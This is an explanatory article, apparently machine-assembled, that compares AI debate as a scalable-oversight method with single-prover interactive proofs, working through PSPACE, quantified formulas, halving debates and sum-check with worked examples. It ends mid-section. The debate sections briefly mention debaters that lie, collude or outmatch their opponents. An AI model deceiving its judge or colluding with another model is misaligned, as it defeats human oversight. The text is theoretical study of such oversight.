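# AI debate and single-prover interactive proofs: two routes to PSPACE

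## What are interactive proofs, AI debate and PSPACE?

Interactive proofs and AI debate are two theoretical models of how a weak but trusted party can get correct answers from a much stronger party it does not trust. In an interactive proof, one strong machine, the prover, tries to convince a checker, the verifier, that a claim is true, and the verifier responds with random challenges. In debate, two strong machines, the debaters, argue against each other, and a checker, the judge, picks the winner. Computer scientists developed interactive proofs in the 1980s, partly for use in cryptography. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. When the checker must finish in a feasible amount of time, both models can settle the same set of problems, called PSPACE.

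Interactive proofs and AI debate address the same problem. Someone has a question that is too hard for them to answer, and access to a machine that can answer it but may lie. Trusting the answer is risky, and they can't redo the machine's work to check it. They need an exchange that lets them accept right answers and reject wrong ones while doing little work themselves.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them, as a function of the input's length $n$. A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. This is the usual model of feasible computation, and the class P consists of the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time. For example, P includes the question of whether a given whole number is prime. A thousand-digit number has too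 many possible divisors to try them all, but cleverer tests have running times that grow only as a power of the number of digits.

NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate is infeasible. One example is whether a map of towns and roads has a Hamiltonian tour, which is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a tour, but anyone who has one can show it to a checker, who only has to trace it along the roads.

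A "no" answer is much harder to prove. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) illustrates this with a fable. King Arthur orders Merlin, who is infinitely intelligent but never trusted, to seat 150 knights at the Round Table so that no one sits next to an enemy. This is the tour problem with knights in place of towns. Merlin sees at once that no such seating exists. He has no short proof of this, and checking every arrangement would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, so Arthur locks him in a cave.

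PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in $n$, however long the computation takes. Because the machine can reuse memory, it can run for an exponentially long time with only polynomial memory. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of perfect play in a game such as Go, with a limit on the number of turns. A machine can determine whether the first player can force a win by exploring every line of play, one after another, while holding only the current line in memory. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists expect all three to differ, though nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE do.

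One problem stands in for the whole of PSPACE. A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about bits (variables that are 0 or 1) built with "there is" and "for all", and the task is to decide whether it is true. The order of the quantifiers matters. "For every $x$ there is a $y$ different from $x$" is true of bits, since $y$ can be the opposite bit, while "there is a $y$ different from every $x$" is false. The general form is

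$$\exists x_1 \forall x_2 \exists x_3 \cdots \; \varphi(x_1, \ldots, x_n),$$

where $\varphi$ is an ordinary logical formula without quantifiers. Once all the bits have values, checking $\varphi$ is easy. The trouble is that there are $2^n$ ways of setting them.

Lyuu (2006) describes deciding a quantified Boolean formula as a game between two players, $\exists$ and $\forall$. Player $\exists$ sets the "there is" bits and tries to make $\varphi$ true, while player $\forall$ sets the "for all" bits and tries to make it false. The quantified statement is true exactly when $\exists$ has a winning strategy. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed in 1973 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A protocol that can decide quantified Boolean formulas can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE.

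### Interactive proofs

In NP, a prover sends a single certificate and a verifier checks it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) let the verifier send messages back to the prover. It compared NP proofs to proofs that can be "written down in a book" and interactive proofs to proofs that can be "explained in class". A lecturer only has to answer the questions that students ask, whereas the writer of a book has to answer every possible question in advance.

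In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. Both read the claim and then take turns sending messages, at most polynomially many, before the verifier accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol should get it accepted with high probability (completeness). If it is false, no prover should get it accepted except with small probability (soundness). IP is the class of problems that have such proofs. The probabilities in both conditions come from the verifier's coin tosses, so the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover and, as they point out, only has to trust its own coins.

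In their first example, the prover claims that $x$ is not a square modulo $m$, where $x$ and $m$ share no factor. A number $x$ is a square modulo $m$ if some whole number, multiplied by itself and divided by $m$, leaves remainder $x$.

1. The verifier picks a random number $r$ that shares no factor with $m$, and tosses a coin out of the prover's sight.
2. On heads it sends the prover the remainder of $r^2$ modulo $m$, and on tails the remainder of $x \cdot r^2$.
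3. The prover has to say which way the coin fell.

If the claim is true, heads always produces a square and tails never does, so a sufficiently powerful prover can always name the toss correctly. If the claim is false, both heads and tails produce random squares, and the prover can only guess. The verifier never works out for itself whether $x$ is a square. It repeats the test $n$ times and accepts if the prover names every toss correctly, so it accepts a false claim with probability $1/2^n$.

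That test would be useless if the prover could see the coins. Theorists call hidden coins private. Babai's own version of the model, which he called an Arthur–Merlin game, uses public coins. The verifier only tosses coins and shows the results during the conversation, then evaluates the exchange at the end. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that private and public coins give the same power for any given number of moves, even though one would expect a verifier with secrets to be stronger. Babai calls the result surprising.

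### The debate game

Irving and colleagues worried about how to train AI systems on human feedback once the systems become more capable than the humans. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. These tasks resemble problems in P. Other tasks resemble problems in NP because a person cannot do them but can recognize success, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Still harder tasks have answers with flaws too subtle for the person to spot. A second system could point out a flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that objection. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim the person can judge.

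The simplest version of the game goes as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each plays to maximize its chance of winning.

The running example of AI debate is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, not everything that bears on the choice, and takes a strong opponent's failure to refute it as evidence about the lines that were not explored. The debates are used for training, and once a system has learned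 to debate well, its users can simply take its opening answer.

Whether this works with people depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their theorem is about an idealized version, in which a fixed, deterministic polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

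### From alternating machines to debate

The mathematics behind debate is older than interactive proofs. *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, set out a theory of alternating machines, after preliminary versions in 1976. Such a machine may have several possible next steps at each point in its computation. In an "existential" state it accepts if at least one of them leads to acceptance, and in a "universal" state only if all of them do. The problems that alternating machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those that ordinary machines solve in polynomial space. An alternating computation is effectively a two-player game, in which one player chooses the steps in existential states and an opponent chooses them in universal ones. The idealized form of debate is this game with two debaters as the players and a judge who inspects where their choices lead.

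Babai and, separately, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. According to Beame, Babai's version grew out of attempts to generalize NP to verifiers that use probability. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff worked in cryptography and used interaction to define zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier of a claim and reveal nothing else.

For the next four years, interactive proofs looked weak. Babai recalls that IP seemed substantially smaller than PSPACE, and he found it plausible that interactive proofs could not even verify "no" answers to NP problems. A result by Fortnow and Sipser about oracles, black boxes that all parties may consult, seemed to confirm this.

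On November 27, 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that he had an interactive proof for the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers that can encode, among many other things, how many Hamiltonian tours a map has. Nisan's protocol needed several provers. Unlike the debaters in a debate, they worked for the same side, and the verifier kept them separate so that it could compare their answers. On December 13, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced a protocol that needed only one prover. In Babai's fable, this is the message that frees Merlin, who can now convince Arthur that the number of peaceful seatings is zero.

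Researchers immediately asked whether the same method could reach all of PSPACE. Babai thinks perhaps slightly more than a dozen people were racing to find out. On December 26, an e-mail arrived from Adi Shamir with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". Shamir's conference paper, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), came out alongside that of Lund and colleagues, and the journal version followed two years later. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an approach to AI alignment in 2018. They do not discuss interactive proofs. They derive their PSPACE result in two sentences from a textbook theorem about quantified formulas, so it descends from work on alternating machines.

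### Two theorems and a puzzle

The debate result, DEBATE = PSPACE, has two parts. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Conversely, no debate of this kind can settle a problem outside PSPACE. This follows from the work of Chandra and colleagues, because a machine with polynomial memory can evaluate the whole game by itself, given enough time.

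Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a polynomial-time verifier using randomness and interaction can check proofs for exactly the problems solvable in polynomial space (PSPACE). By definition, an interactive proof only supports "yes" answers, while a debater can also argue "no". This difference doesn't matter for PSPACE, because reversing the answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, so a single prover can prove whichever answer is correct.

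Both theorems give the strong machines unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues warn that their complexity arguments are analogies, and they do not expect any practical machine-learning system to solve all of PSPACE. The theorems do establish that, in principle, a checker's weakness is not what limits the answers it can safely obtain.

*Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000), written long before anyone proposed debate for AI, describes a game in which Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. Barrington and Maciel find it surprising that a Bob with only polynomial time and some random numbers can settle the same problems as a clever Bob. The clever Bob corresponds to the second powerful AI in a debate, and the Bob with random numbers corresponds to the verifier in an interactive proof.

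Debate needs two AIs of roughly equal ability, since Irving and colleagues concede that a debater who is too strong may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Training must also keep the two opposed so that they do not collude. A single-prover interactive proof has neither requirement. Both models can settle the same class of problems, PSPACE, so a reason to add a second AI would have to come from something else, such as how hard the honest side has to work or what happens to the protocol when the right answer depends on a person's judgement.

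## How do two debaters settle a PSPACE question?

Debate can settle any PSPACE question because two debaters can play a quantified Boolean formula as a game. Alice claims the formula is true and sets the "there is" variables, while Bob claims it is false and sets the "for all" variables. They choose values from left to right, and each sees every earlier choice. Once every variable has a value, the judge checks in polynomial time whether the values make the quantifier-free part $\varphi$ true. Alice wins if they do, and Bob wins otherwise.

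For example, suppose Alice defends the formula

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; (x \neq y).$$

The formula "there is an $x$ different from every $y$", where $x$ and $y$ are bits, is false because no bit differs from itself. Alice, who defends it, has to choose $x$ first, and Bob then picks the same bit for $y$. The judge compares the two bits, finds them equal and declares Bob the winner. Alice always loses, and the judge uses no randomness. A single prover defending this formula faces no opponent who could copy its bit, so the verifier has to expose the lie with random numbers. Swapping the quantifiers gives "for all $y$ there is an $x$ different from $y$". Bob then has to choose first, so Alice can pick the opposite bit and always wins.

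### The proof

Irving and colleagues build up to PSPACE by adding one statement at a time. Let $H$ be the judge's algorithm and $q$ the question. With no statements from the debaters, the judge computes $H(q)$ and can settle only problems in P. One statement $x$ from Alice acts as a certificate, so the judge can settle problems in NP. If Bob may reply with $y$, the question becomes whether $\exists x \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ holds.

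Choosing a vacation has this two-statement form if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names a place, and Bob names a better one if there is one, so Alice is sure to win only if she names the best. Each further statement adds a quantifier. Any fixed number of statements reaches only some level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts at P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. Debate reaches all of PSPACE only if the number of statements grows with the length of the question.

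Their Theorem 1, that debate reaches all of PSPACE, rests on the PSPACE-completeness of quantified formulas. For any problem $L$ in PSPACE, this supplies a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and a polynomial number $n$ of statements such that

$$q \in L \iff \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1.$$

Here $q \in L$ means that the right answer to $q$ is "yes". $H$ is the judge, and Alice and Bob supply the $x$'s in turn. We only need to check that the debater with the right answer can always win.

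Suppose the formula is true. If it begins with "there is", at least one value of the first variable leaves a true formula, and Alice picks one that does. If it begins with "for all", the formula stays true whatever value Bob picks. Either way, the formula loses a quantifier and stays true. When no quantifiers are left, the judge computes 1 and Alice wins.

If the formula is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way. A false "there is" statement stays false whatever value Alice picks, and a false "for all" statement fails for at least one value, which Bob picks. So only the debater defending the right answer has a winning strategy. In the full version of debate, where the debaters choose their own answers, a debater who expects strong opposition therefore does best to choose the right answer.

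### Why one line of play is enough

A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ possible assignments, about $10^{30}$, and the judge sees one of them. If the debaters had chosen that assignment at random, it would tell the judge very little. In the formula about $x$ and $y$, two of the four assignments satisfy $x \neq y$, yet the formula is false. The opposite can happen too. Consider

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3\; \big[(x_1 = 1 \text{ or } x_2 = 1) \text{ and } x_2 \neq x_3\big].$$

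Only three of the eight assignments satisfy the condition in brackets. The formula is still true, because Alice can set $x_1 = 1$ and, after Bob chooses $x_2$, set $x_3$ to the opposite bit.

The one assignment is informative because each debater was trying to win. At every turn Bob could have steered towards any branch that was bad for Alice, so if he plays perfectly and still loses, no such branch existed. A weak player's defeat shows much less, because a weak player can lose even with a true claim. In the three-variable formula, Alice does this if she opens with $x_1 = 0$, since Bob then picks $x_2 = 0$ and the first condition fails. The judge cannot tell from the final bits whether the loser was wrong or just played badly.

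Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can check the rules and count the score, and the winner is probably the better player. The MIT complexity theory lecture *PSPACE-Complete problems, Complexity as Games* gives a simpler example. Two players take turns naming cities, and each city must begin with the last letter of the one before: Austin, Newark, Kalamazoo, Opelika. They may not repeat a city, and a player who gets stuck loses. Deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete when the game uses an arbitrary network of permitted moves instead of the world's cities. To referee a single game, one only has to check that each move was permitted and that the players never repeated a place.

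Theorem 1 shows that a winning strategy exists, but gives no practical way to find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly analyses debates in which both debaters already know how the judge decides. Debate is a training method, so in practice the debaters have to learn this. In the paper's model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and get a single verdict on each debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a constant number of mistakes. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes perfect play against a known judge, but it means that one can't infer from the theorem that training two AIs to win debates will make them play the winning strategy.

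### Halving a disputed computation

Disputes are more often about the result of a long computation than about a quantified formula. The standard proof that evaluating quantified formulas is PSPACE-complete shows how to translate the computation into a formula, and the translation also yields a debate that looks practical.

A configuration is a complete snapshot of a machine in the middle of a computation, including the contents of its memory. Suppose that writing one down takes $S$ bits. The machine then has at most $2^S$ configurations. If a deterministic machine ever returns to an earlier configuration, it repeats itself forever, so a computation that finishes must do so within $2^S$ steps. Let $R_k(C, D)$ mean that the machine gets from configuration $C$ to configuration $D$ in at most $2^k$ steps. The obvious way to break this claim down is to ask for a configuration $E$ in the middle:

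$$R_k(C,D) = \exists E\; \big[R_{k-1}(C,E) \text{ and } R_{k-1}(E,D)\big].$$

This is correct but useless, as the MIT lecture points out. The right-hand side contains two copies of the smaller claim, so the formula roughly doubles in length at each level and ends up exponentially long. A "for all" quantifier gets rid of the second copy:

$$R_k(C,D) = \exists E\; \forall (X,Y) \in \{(C,E),\,(E,D)\}\;\; R_{k-1}(X,Y).$$

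Now each level adds only about $S$ symbols. There are about $S$ levels, so the whole formula has a length of about $S^2$.

In the quantifier game, Alice plays the "there is" in this formula by supplying the midpoint, and Bob plays the "for all" by choosing one of the two halves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write this out as a protocol for a computation of $T$ steps.

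1. Alice claims that the machine starts from the given input and accepts after $T$ steps.
2. She states the configuration halfway through.
3. Bob says which half is wrong.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that half, until the disputed stretch is a single step.
5. The judge checks that step, and also checks that every configuration Alice wrote down is a valid one.

If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint Alice names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half, and Alice has to defend another false claim covering half as many steps. This repeats until she is defending a single false step. In the standard model of a computer, one step changes at most three neighbouring symbols of the configuration, so the judge can easily spot the error. If the original claim is true and Alice reports the real midpoints, both halves are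 true every time, so she can defend whichever one Bob attacks.

A debate about a computation of $T$ steps takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so $2^{100}$ steps take 100 rounds, although the debaters may have to run the whole computation to know what to say. Irving and colleagues see this as an answer to the worry that some arguments can't be shortened because every step depends on the previous one. If Alice states the conclusion of the first half of an argument, Bob can accept it and dispute the second half, and the judge never has to follow the first half.

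Halving works only if each step has one correct outcome. Suppose the computation simulates 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and Alice claims that all came up heads. That result is extremely unlikely, but Bob can't point to a wrong step, since any single toss could have come up heads. More generally, Irving and colleagues note that a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is misleading.

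Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question makes the simulation deterministic again, so the theorem still applies. It is doubtful that practical AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later found a protocol in which both debaters contribute to each random draw, so that neither controls the result. The protocol is most useful for computations whose results change little when the probabilities are slightly wrong.

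### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also apply halving to counting. Suppose the question is how many primes are below $2^{20}$ (1,048,576). The right answer is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026.

Alice first has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. Say she claims 43,390 primes below 524,288, which is correct, and 38,636 from there upwards, which is one too many. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 82,026. Bob, who knows the real counts, disputes the upper half. Alice now has to split 38,636 between the upper two quarters of the range. The true counts add up to only 38,635, which the judge would reject, so at least one of her new numbers must also be false.

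Each round halves the number of candidates, from about a million to 524,288, then 262,144, until one is left after 20 rounds. If Alice puts the extra prime in the upper half every time, the last candidate is 1,048,575, and she has to claim that it is prime. She loses when the judge runs a primality test, though the test is unnecessary here because the number ends in 5. If she instead overstates one half and understates the other, Bob can pursue either half, and she will end up either calling a composite number prime or denying that a prime number is prime. The judge does 20 additions and one primality test in the whole debate.

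There are $2^n$ numbers of up to $n$ bits, but the debate over how many of them are prime takes only $n$ rounds. The fastest method of counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. At 200 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ steps for a machine working alone, compared with 200 rounds for a judge with two debaters. The theorem assumes that the debaters already know the counts.

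The same approach works for other totals, and for averages, but it has drawbacks with human judges. Even a question about the mean of a large data set requires a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. The debaters must also describe each subset in a way the judge can understand. This is easy for primes, since every subset is a range of whole numbers.

### Why debate cannot go beyond PSPACE

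A debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can't settle questions outside PSPACE, even if the debaters have unlimited computing power, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who would win.

Give every possible finished debate the value 1 if the judge would choose Alice and 0 if the judge would choose Bob. Then work backwards. At a point where Alice is about to speak, the value is the maximum over her possible statements, because she will choose the best one for herself. Where Bob is about to speak, it is the minimum. The value of the whole debate is

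$$\max_{x_0}\, \min_{x_1}\, \max_{x_2} \cdots\; H(q, x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}),$$

which is 1 if Alice can force a win and 0 if Bob can.

The tree of possible debates is exponentially large, but the solver doesn't need to store it. The solver in the MIT lecture sets the first variable to 0, evaluates what remains, and keeps only the one-bit result. It then sets the variable to 1 and repeats the process in the same memory. At a "there is" variable it accepts if at least one of the two results is 1, and at a "for all" variable only if both are. At any moment it holds one sequence of moves, a few bits of bookkeeping for each level, and the workspace it needs to run the judge's algorithm. The method also works for longer statements, because the solver can treat each one as several one-bit moves by the same debater.

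A machine can evaluate the halving game with about $S^2$ bits of memory, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. The tree has a height of about $S$, and at each level the machine stores two or three configurations of about $S$ bits each.

If a debate has 100 one-bit moves, a machine that checked a billion finished debates per second would need about 40 trillion years to check every possible one. The judge only has to check one, but relies on Alice and Bob to have found the best moves.

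## How does a single prover settle the same question?

A single prover settles a PSPACE question by answering the verifier's questions about a polynomial. The verifier rewrites the quantified Boolean formula as a polynomial, which has a value at every number, not just 0 and 1, and asks the prover about it at random numbers. A prover who lies about the formula then almost always has to keep lying about the polynomial, until the verifier reaches a claim it can check itself.

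In a debate, Bob refutes a false "for all" statement by choosing a value for which it fails. A lone prover has no reason to do this, and a verifier that sets the "for all" bits by tossing coins will usually miss the failure. For example, the claim that any 100 bits include at least one 1 fails only when all the bits are 0, which is one assignment out of $2^{100}$. Polynomials solve this problem because a false claim about a polynomial is wrong at almost every number, so a random number exposes the error nearly as reliably as one that Bob chose.

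### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Arithmetization replaces each logical operation with an arithmetic one that gives the same result on bits.

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| NOT $a$ | $1-a$ |
| $a$ AND $b$ | $ab$ |
| $a$ OR $b$ | $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ |

*IP, PH, and PSPACE* (Beame and Lowd, 2004) derives the rule for OR from the rules for AND and NOT. Since "$a$ or $b$" is false only when both $a$ and $b$ are false, it becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, which equals $a+b-ab$.

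Take the false formula that Alice had to defend, $\exists x\,\forall y\,(x \neq y)$. Two bits differ if at least one of them is 1 and they are not both 1, so the condition $x \neq y$ becomes

$$P(x,y) = (x+y-xy)(1-xy).$$

The polynomial $(x+y-xy)(1-xy)$ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. We can also set $x=5$ and $y=3$, which gives $(5+3-15)(1-15) = (-7)(-14) = 98$. This result has no logical meaning because 5 and 3 are not truth values, but the verifier can compute it about as easily as it can for bits. The verifier needs the formula written out to do this, so the method fails when the condition depends on a black box.

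The verifier does all its arithmetic modulo a prime $q$, which keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite set to draw from. With $q=101$, the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0, so 102 is the same as 1 and $-20$ is the same as 81.

### Why a lie about a polynomial shows

The degree of a polynomial in one variable is the highest power it contains, so $x-x^2$ has degree 2. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most $d$ numbers. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ that isn't zero everywhere, and it is zero at each number where the two agree. Each such number $r$ contributes a factor $(x-r)$, and the difference can have at most $d$ such factors. When $d=1$, this means that two different straight lines cross at most once.

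The modulus has to be prime for this to work. Modulo 8, for instance, $x^2-1$ has degree 2 but is zero at four numbers: 1, 3, 5 and 7.

If the verifier draws one of $q$ numbers at random, two different polynomials therefore agree at that number with probability at most $d/q$. Different logical formulas, however, can agree on almost every assignment. For example, "all 20 bits are 1" and a statement that is always false have different truth values on only one of about a million assignments. Arithmetization turns these statements into the polynomials $x_1x_2\cdots x_{20}$ and 0. Modulo 101, these differ wherever no variable is 0, which is about 82% of all points, and a larger prime brings this share close to 100%.

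### Checking a sum

In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) showed how to build a proof on this property. Their protocol checks a claimed value of the permanent of an $n \times n$ table. To compute the permanent, one takes every way of choosing $n$ entries with no two in the same row or column, multiplies the entries in each choice, and adds up the $n!$ products. The permanent can also be computed from the permanents of $n$ smaller tables, each made by removing the first row and a different column.

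A prover who gives a false value for the large table must also give a false value for at least one smaller table, or the totals won't match. The verifier doesn't know which one, and following up all of them would mean checking $n!$ cases again.

The verifier solves this by merging two claims into one. Let $C$ and $D$ be tables with $r$ rows each, and suppose the prover has claimed a value for the permanent of each. The table $C+t(D-C)$ is $C$ when $t=0$ and $D$ when $t=1$, and its permanent is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $r$. The verifier asks the prover for this polynomial and checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims. If either claim is false, any polynomial that passes this check differs from the true one and agrees with it for at most $r$ values of $t$. The verifier then picks $t$ at random, which leaves one claim about one table. If either original claim was false,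 the new one is almost certainly false too.

The verifier alternates these two steps until it reaches a table with a single entry, whose permanent is that entry. Lund and colleagues work modulo a prime $p$ larger than $n!$, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability below $n^3/p$. An honest prover only has to compute permanents, so someone with an untrusted program for permanents can check its answers by using the program as the prover.

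Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, then applied the idea directly to Boolean formulas, without going through permanents. Theorists call this version sum-check. Suppose the prover claims that exactly $S$ assignments satisfy $\varphi(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$. If $P$ is the arithmetization of $\varphi$, then $S$ should equal the sum of $P$ over all $2^n$ assignments. Wu's *The sum-check protocol* describes the exchange as follows.

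1. The prover sends a polynomial $p(z)$ in one variable. It should be the sum that results from setting $x_1=z$ and adding up over all bits for the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that the degree is not too high and that $p(0)+p(1)=S$.
3. It draws a random number $r_1$ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the remaining sum, with $x_1=r_1$, equals $p(r_1)$.
4. They do the same for $x_2$, $x_3$ and so on.
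5. Once every variable has a number, the verifier computes $P(r_1,\ldots,r_n)$ itself and compares.

Three of the eight assignments satisfy the condition "$x_1=1$ or $x_2=1$, and $x_2 \neq x_3$". The true first polynomial is $1+z$, because one satisfying assignment has $x_1=0$ and two have $x_1=1$. A prover who claims that four assignments satisfy the condition might send $1+2z$ instead, since its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to four. The two polynomials agree only at 0. If the verifier draws 10, the prover has to defend the value 21 when the true value is 11.

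In the debate about primes, Alice also split a false total into two parts, and Bob pointed the judge to the wrong one. Here the parts are $p(0)$ and $p(1)$, and nobody tells the verifier which of them is wrong. The verifier therefore picks a random $r$, which tests both parts at once because a polynomial that is wrong at 0 or at 1 is wrong almost everywhere. If the verifier tossed a coin to choose one part instead, a prover who hid the lie in only one of them would escape half the time in every round. After 20 rounds, the verifier would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of still checking a false claim.

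A prover that claims a false total goes undetected only if it is lucky in at least one of the $n$ rounds. Wu shows that the chance of this is at most $n d/q$ if the polynomials have degree at most $d$.

### Quantifiers as operations on polynomials

Sum-check proves how many assignments satisfy a condition, but this number doesn't tell us whether a quantified formula is true. For that, the quantifiers themselves have to become arithmetic. "For all $x$" means that the condition holds for $x=0$ and for $x=1$, so it follows the rule for AND. "There is an $x$" means that it holds for $x=0$ or for $x=1$, so it follows the rule for OR:

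$$\forall x:\; p(0)\cdot p(1) \qquad\qquad \exists x:\; 1-(1-p(0))(1-p(1)).$$

Applying these rules to every quantifier, from the innermost outwards, gives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The prover has to convince the verifier that the result is 1. They proceed as in sum-check, starting with the outermost quantifier, except that the verifier checks the product rule or the OR rule instead of the sum.

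In the formula $\exists x\,\forall y\,(x \neq y)$, the "for all" part becomes

$$P(x,0)\cdot P(x,1) = x(1-x) = x-x^2.$$

This is 0 at both bits because no bit differs from every bit. The quantifier "there is an $x$" then gives $1-(1-0)(1-0)=0$, so the formula is false. Suppose a cheating prover claims that the value is 1 and the verifier works modulo 101.

1. The cheat has to send a polynomial in $x$. The true one, $x-x^2$, would fail the check at once because it leads to 0. The cheat sends $x$ instead, which passes: its values are 0 and 1, and $1-(1-0)(1-1)=1$.
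2. The verifier draws 5. The cheat's polynomial gives 5 there, while the true value is $5-25=-20$, which is 81. The cheat now has to defend the claim that $P(5,0)\cdot P(5,1)=5$.
3. The cheat has to send a polynomial in $y$. The true one is $5-29y+20y^2$, with the values 5 and $-4$ at the two bits. The cheat sends $5-4y$, with the values 5 and 1, whose product is 5 as claimed.
4. The verifier draws 3. The cheat's polynomial gives $5-12=-7$, which is 94.
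5. No quantifiers are left, so the verifier computes $P(5,3)$ for itself. It gets 98 instead of 94 and rejects.

With these particular lies, the cheat could have escaped if the verifier had drawn 0 in the first round. The false polynomial and the true one would both have given 0, and the cheat could have told the truth from then on. Drawing 0 or 77 in the second round would have had the same effect. The cheat's total chance of escaping was about 3%.

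The prover could have done slightly better by opening with $3x-2x^2$, which also passes the first check and agrees with the true polynomial at both 0 and 2. No false polynomial can agree with the true one at more than two points, because both have degree at most 2. A cheating prover therefore escapes with probability at most 2/101 in each round, and at most 4/101 over the two rounds. The prover must send each polynomial before it learns that round's random number, because otherwise it could choose a false polynomial that gives the true value at that number.

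An honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier whatever numbers it draws. Swapping the quantifiers gives $\forall y\,\exists x\,(x \neq y)$, which is true. The prover sends the true polynomial $1-y+y^2$, which equals 1 at both $y=0$ and $y=1$. If the verifier draws $y=5$, the value is 21. The prover then sends $5-29x+20x^2$, which passes the OR rule because $1-(1-5)(1+4)=21$. If the verifier then draws $x=3$, the prover's polynomial gives 98. The verifier computes 98 from the formula itself and accepts.

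### Why the degrees explode

This method fails for longer formulas. In the usual form of the problem, $\varphi$ is an AND of $m$ clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. Each clause becomes a polynomial of degree 3, and their product has degree at most $3m$, which is manageable.

Each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree. The "for all" rule eliminates one variable by taking the product $p(0)\cdot p(1)$, but both factors still contain the other variables. If each factor has degree $d$ in one of them, the product can have degree $2d$. The "there is" rule has the same effect because it also multiplies two such polynomials. Katz (2011) calculates in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that the degree can reach $2^n\cdot 3m$ after $n$ quantifiers. With 100 variables, the prover's first message could contain more than $10^{30}$ coefficients, too many for a polynomial-time verifier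 to read. Sum-check doesn't have this problem because adding two polynomials of degree $d$ gives another of degree at most $d$.

### Degree reduction

High powers are unnecessary because the quantifiers only use the values at 0 and 1, and any power of a bit equals the bit itself. Katz gives the example of

$$x_1^5x_2^4+x_1^6+x_1^7x_2,$$

which has the same values on bits as $2x_1x_2+x_1$. For a polynomial $p$ in the variable $x$, degree reduction makes the replacement

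$$p(x) \;\longrightarrow\; (1-x)\,p(0)+x\,p(1).$$

The new polynomial is the straight line through the values of $p$ at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. It has degree at most 1 in $x$, and the quantifiers keep the same values as before. Any other variables in $p$ stay as they are.

The verifier needs a separate round to check each degree reduction, because the original and reduced polynomials differ at numbers other than 0 and 1. In the formula about $x$ and $y$, the reduction turns $x-x^2$ into the constant 0, since $x-x^2$ is 0 at both bits. At $x=5$, the reduced polynomial is still 0, but the original is 81.

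At the start of such a round, $x$ already has a random value $r$, and the prover has claimed that the reduced polynomial has the value $v$ there. The prover sends the polynomial $p$ as it was before the reduction. The verifier checks that

$$(1-r)\,p(0)+r\,p(1)=v,$$

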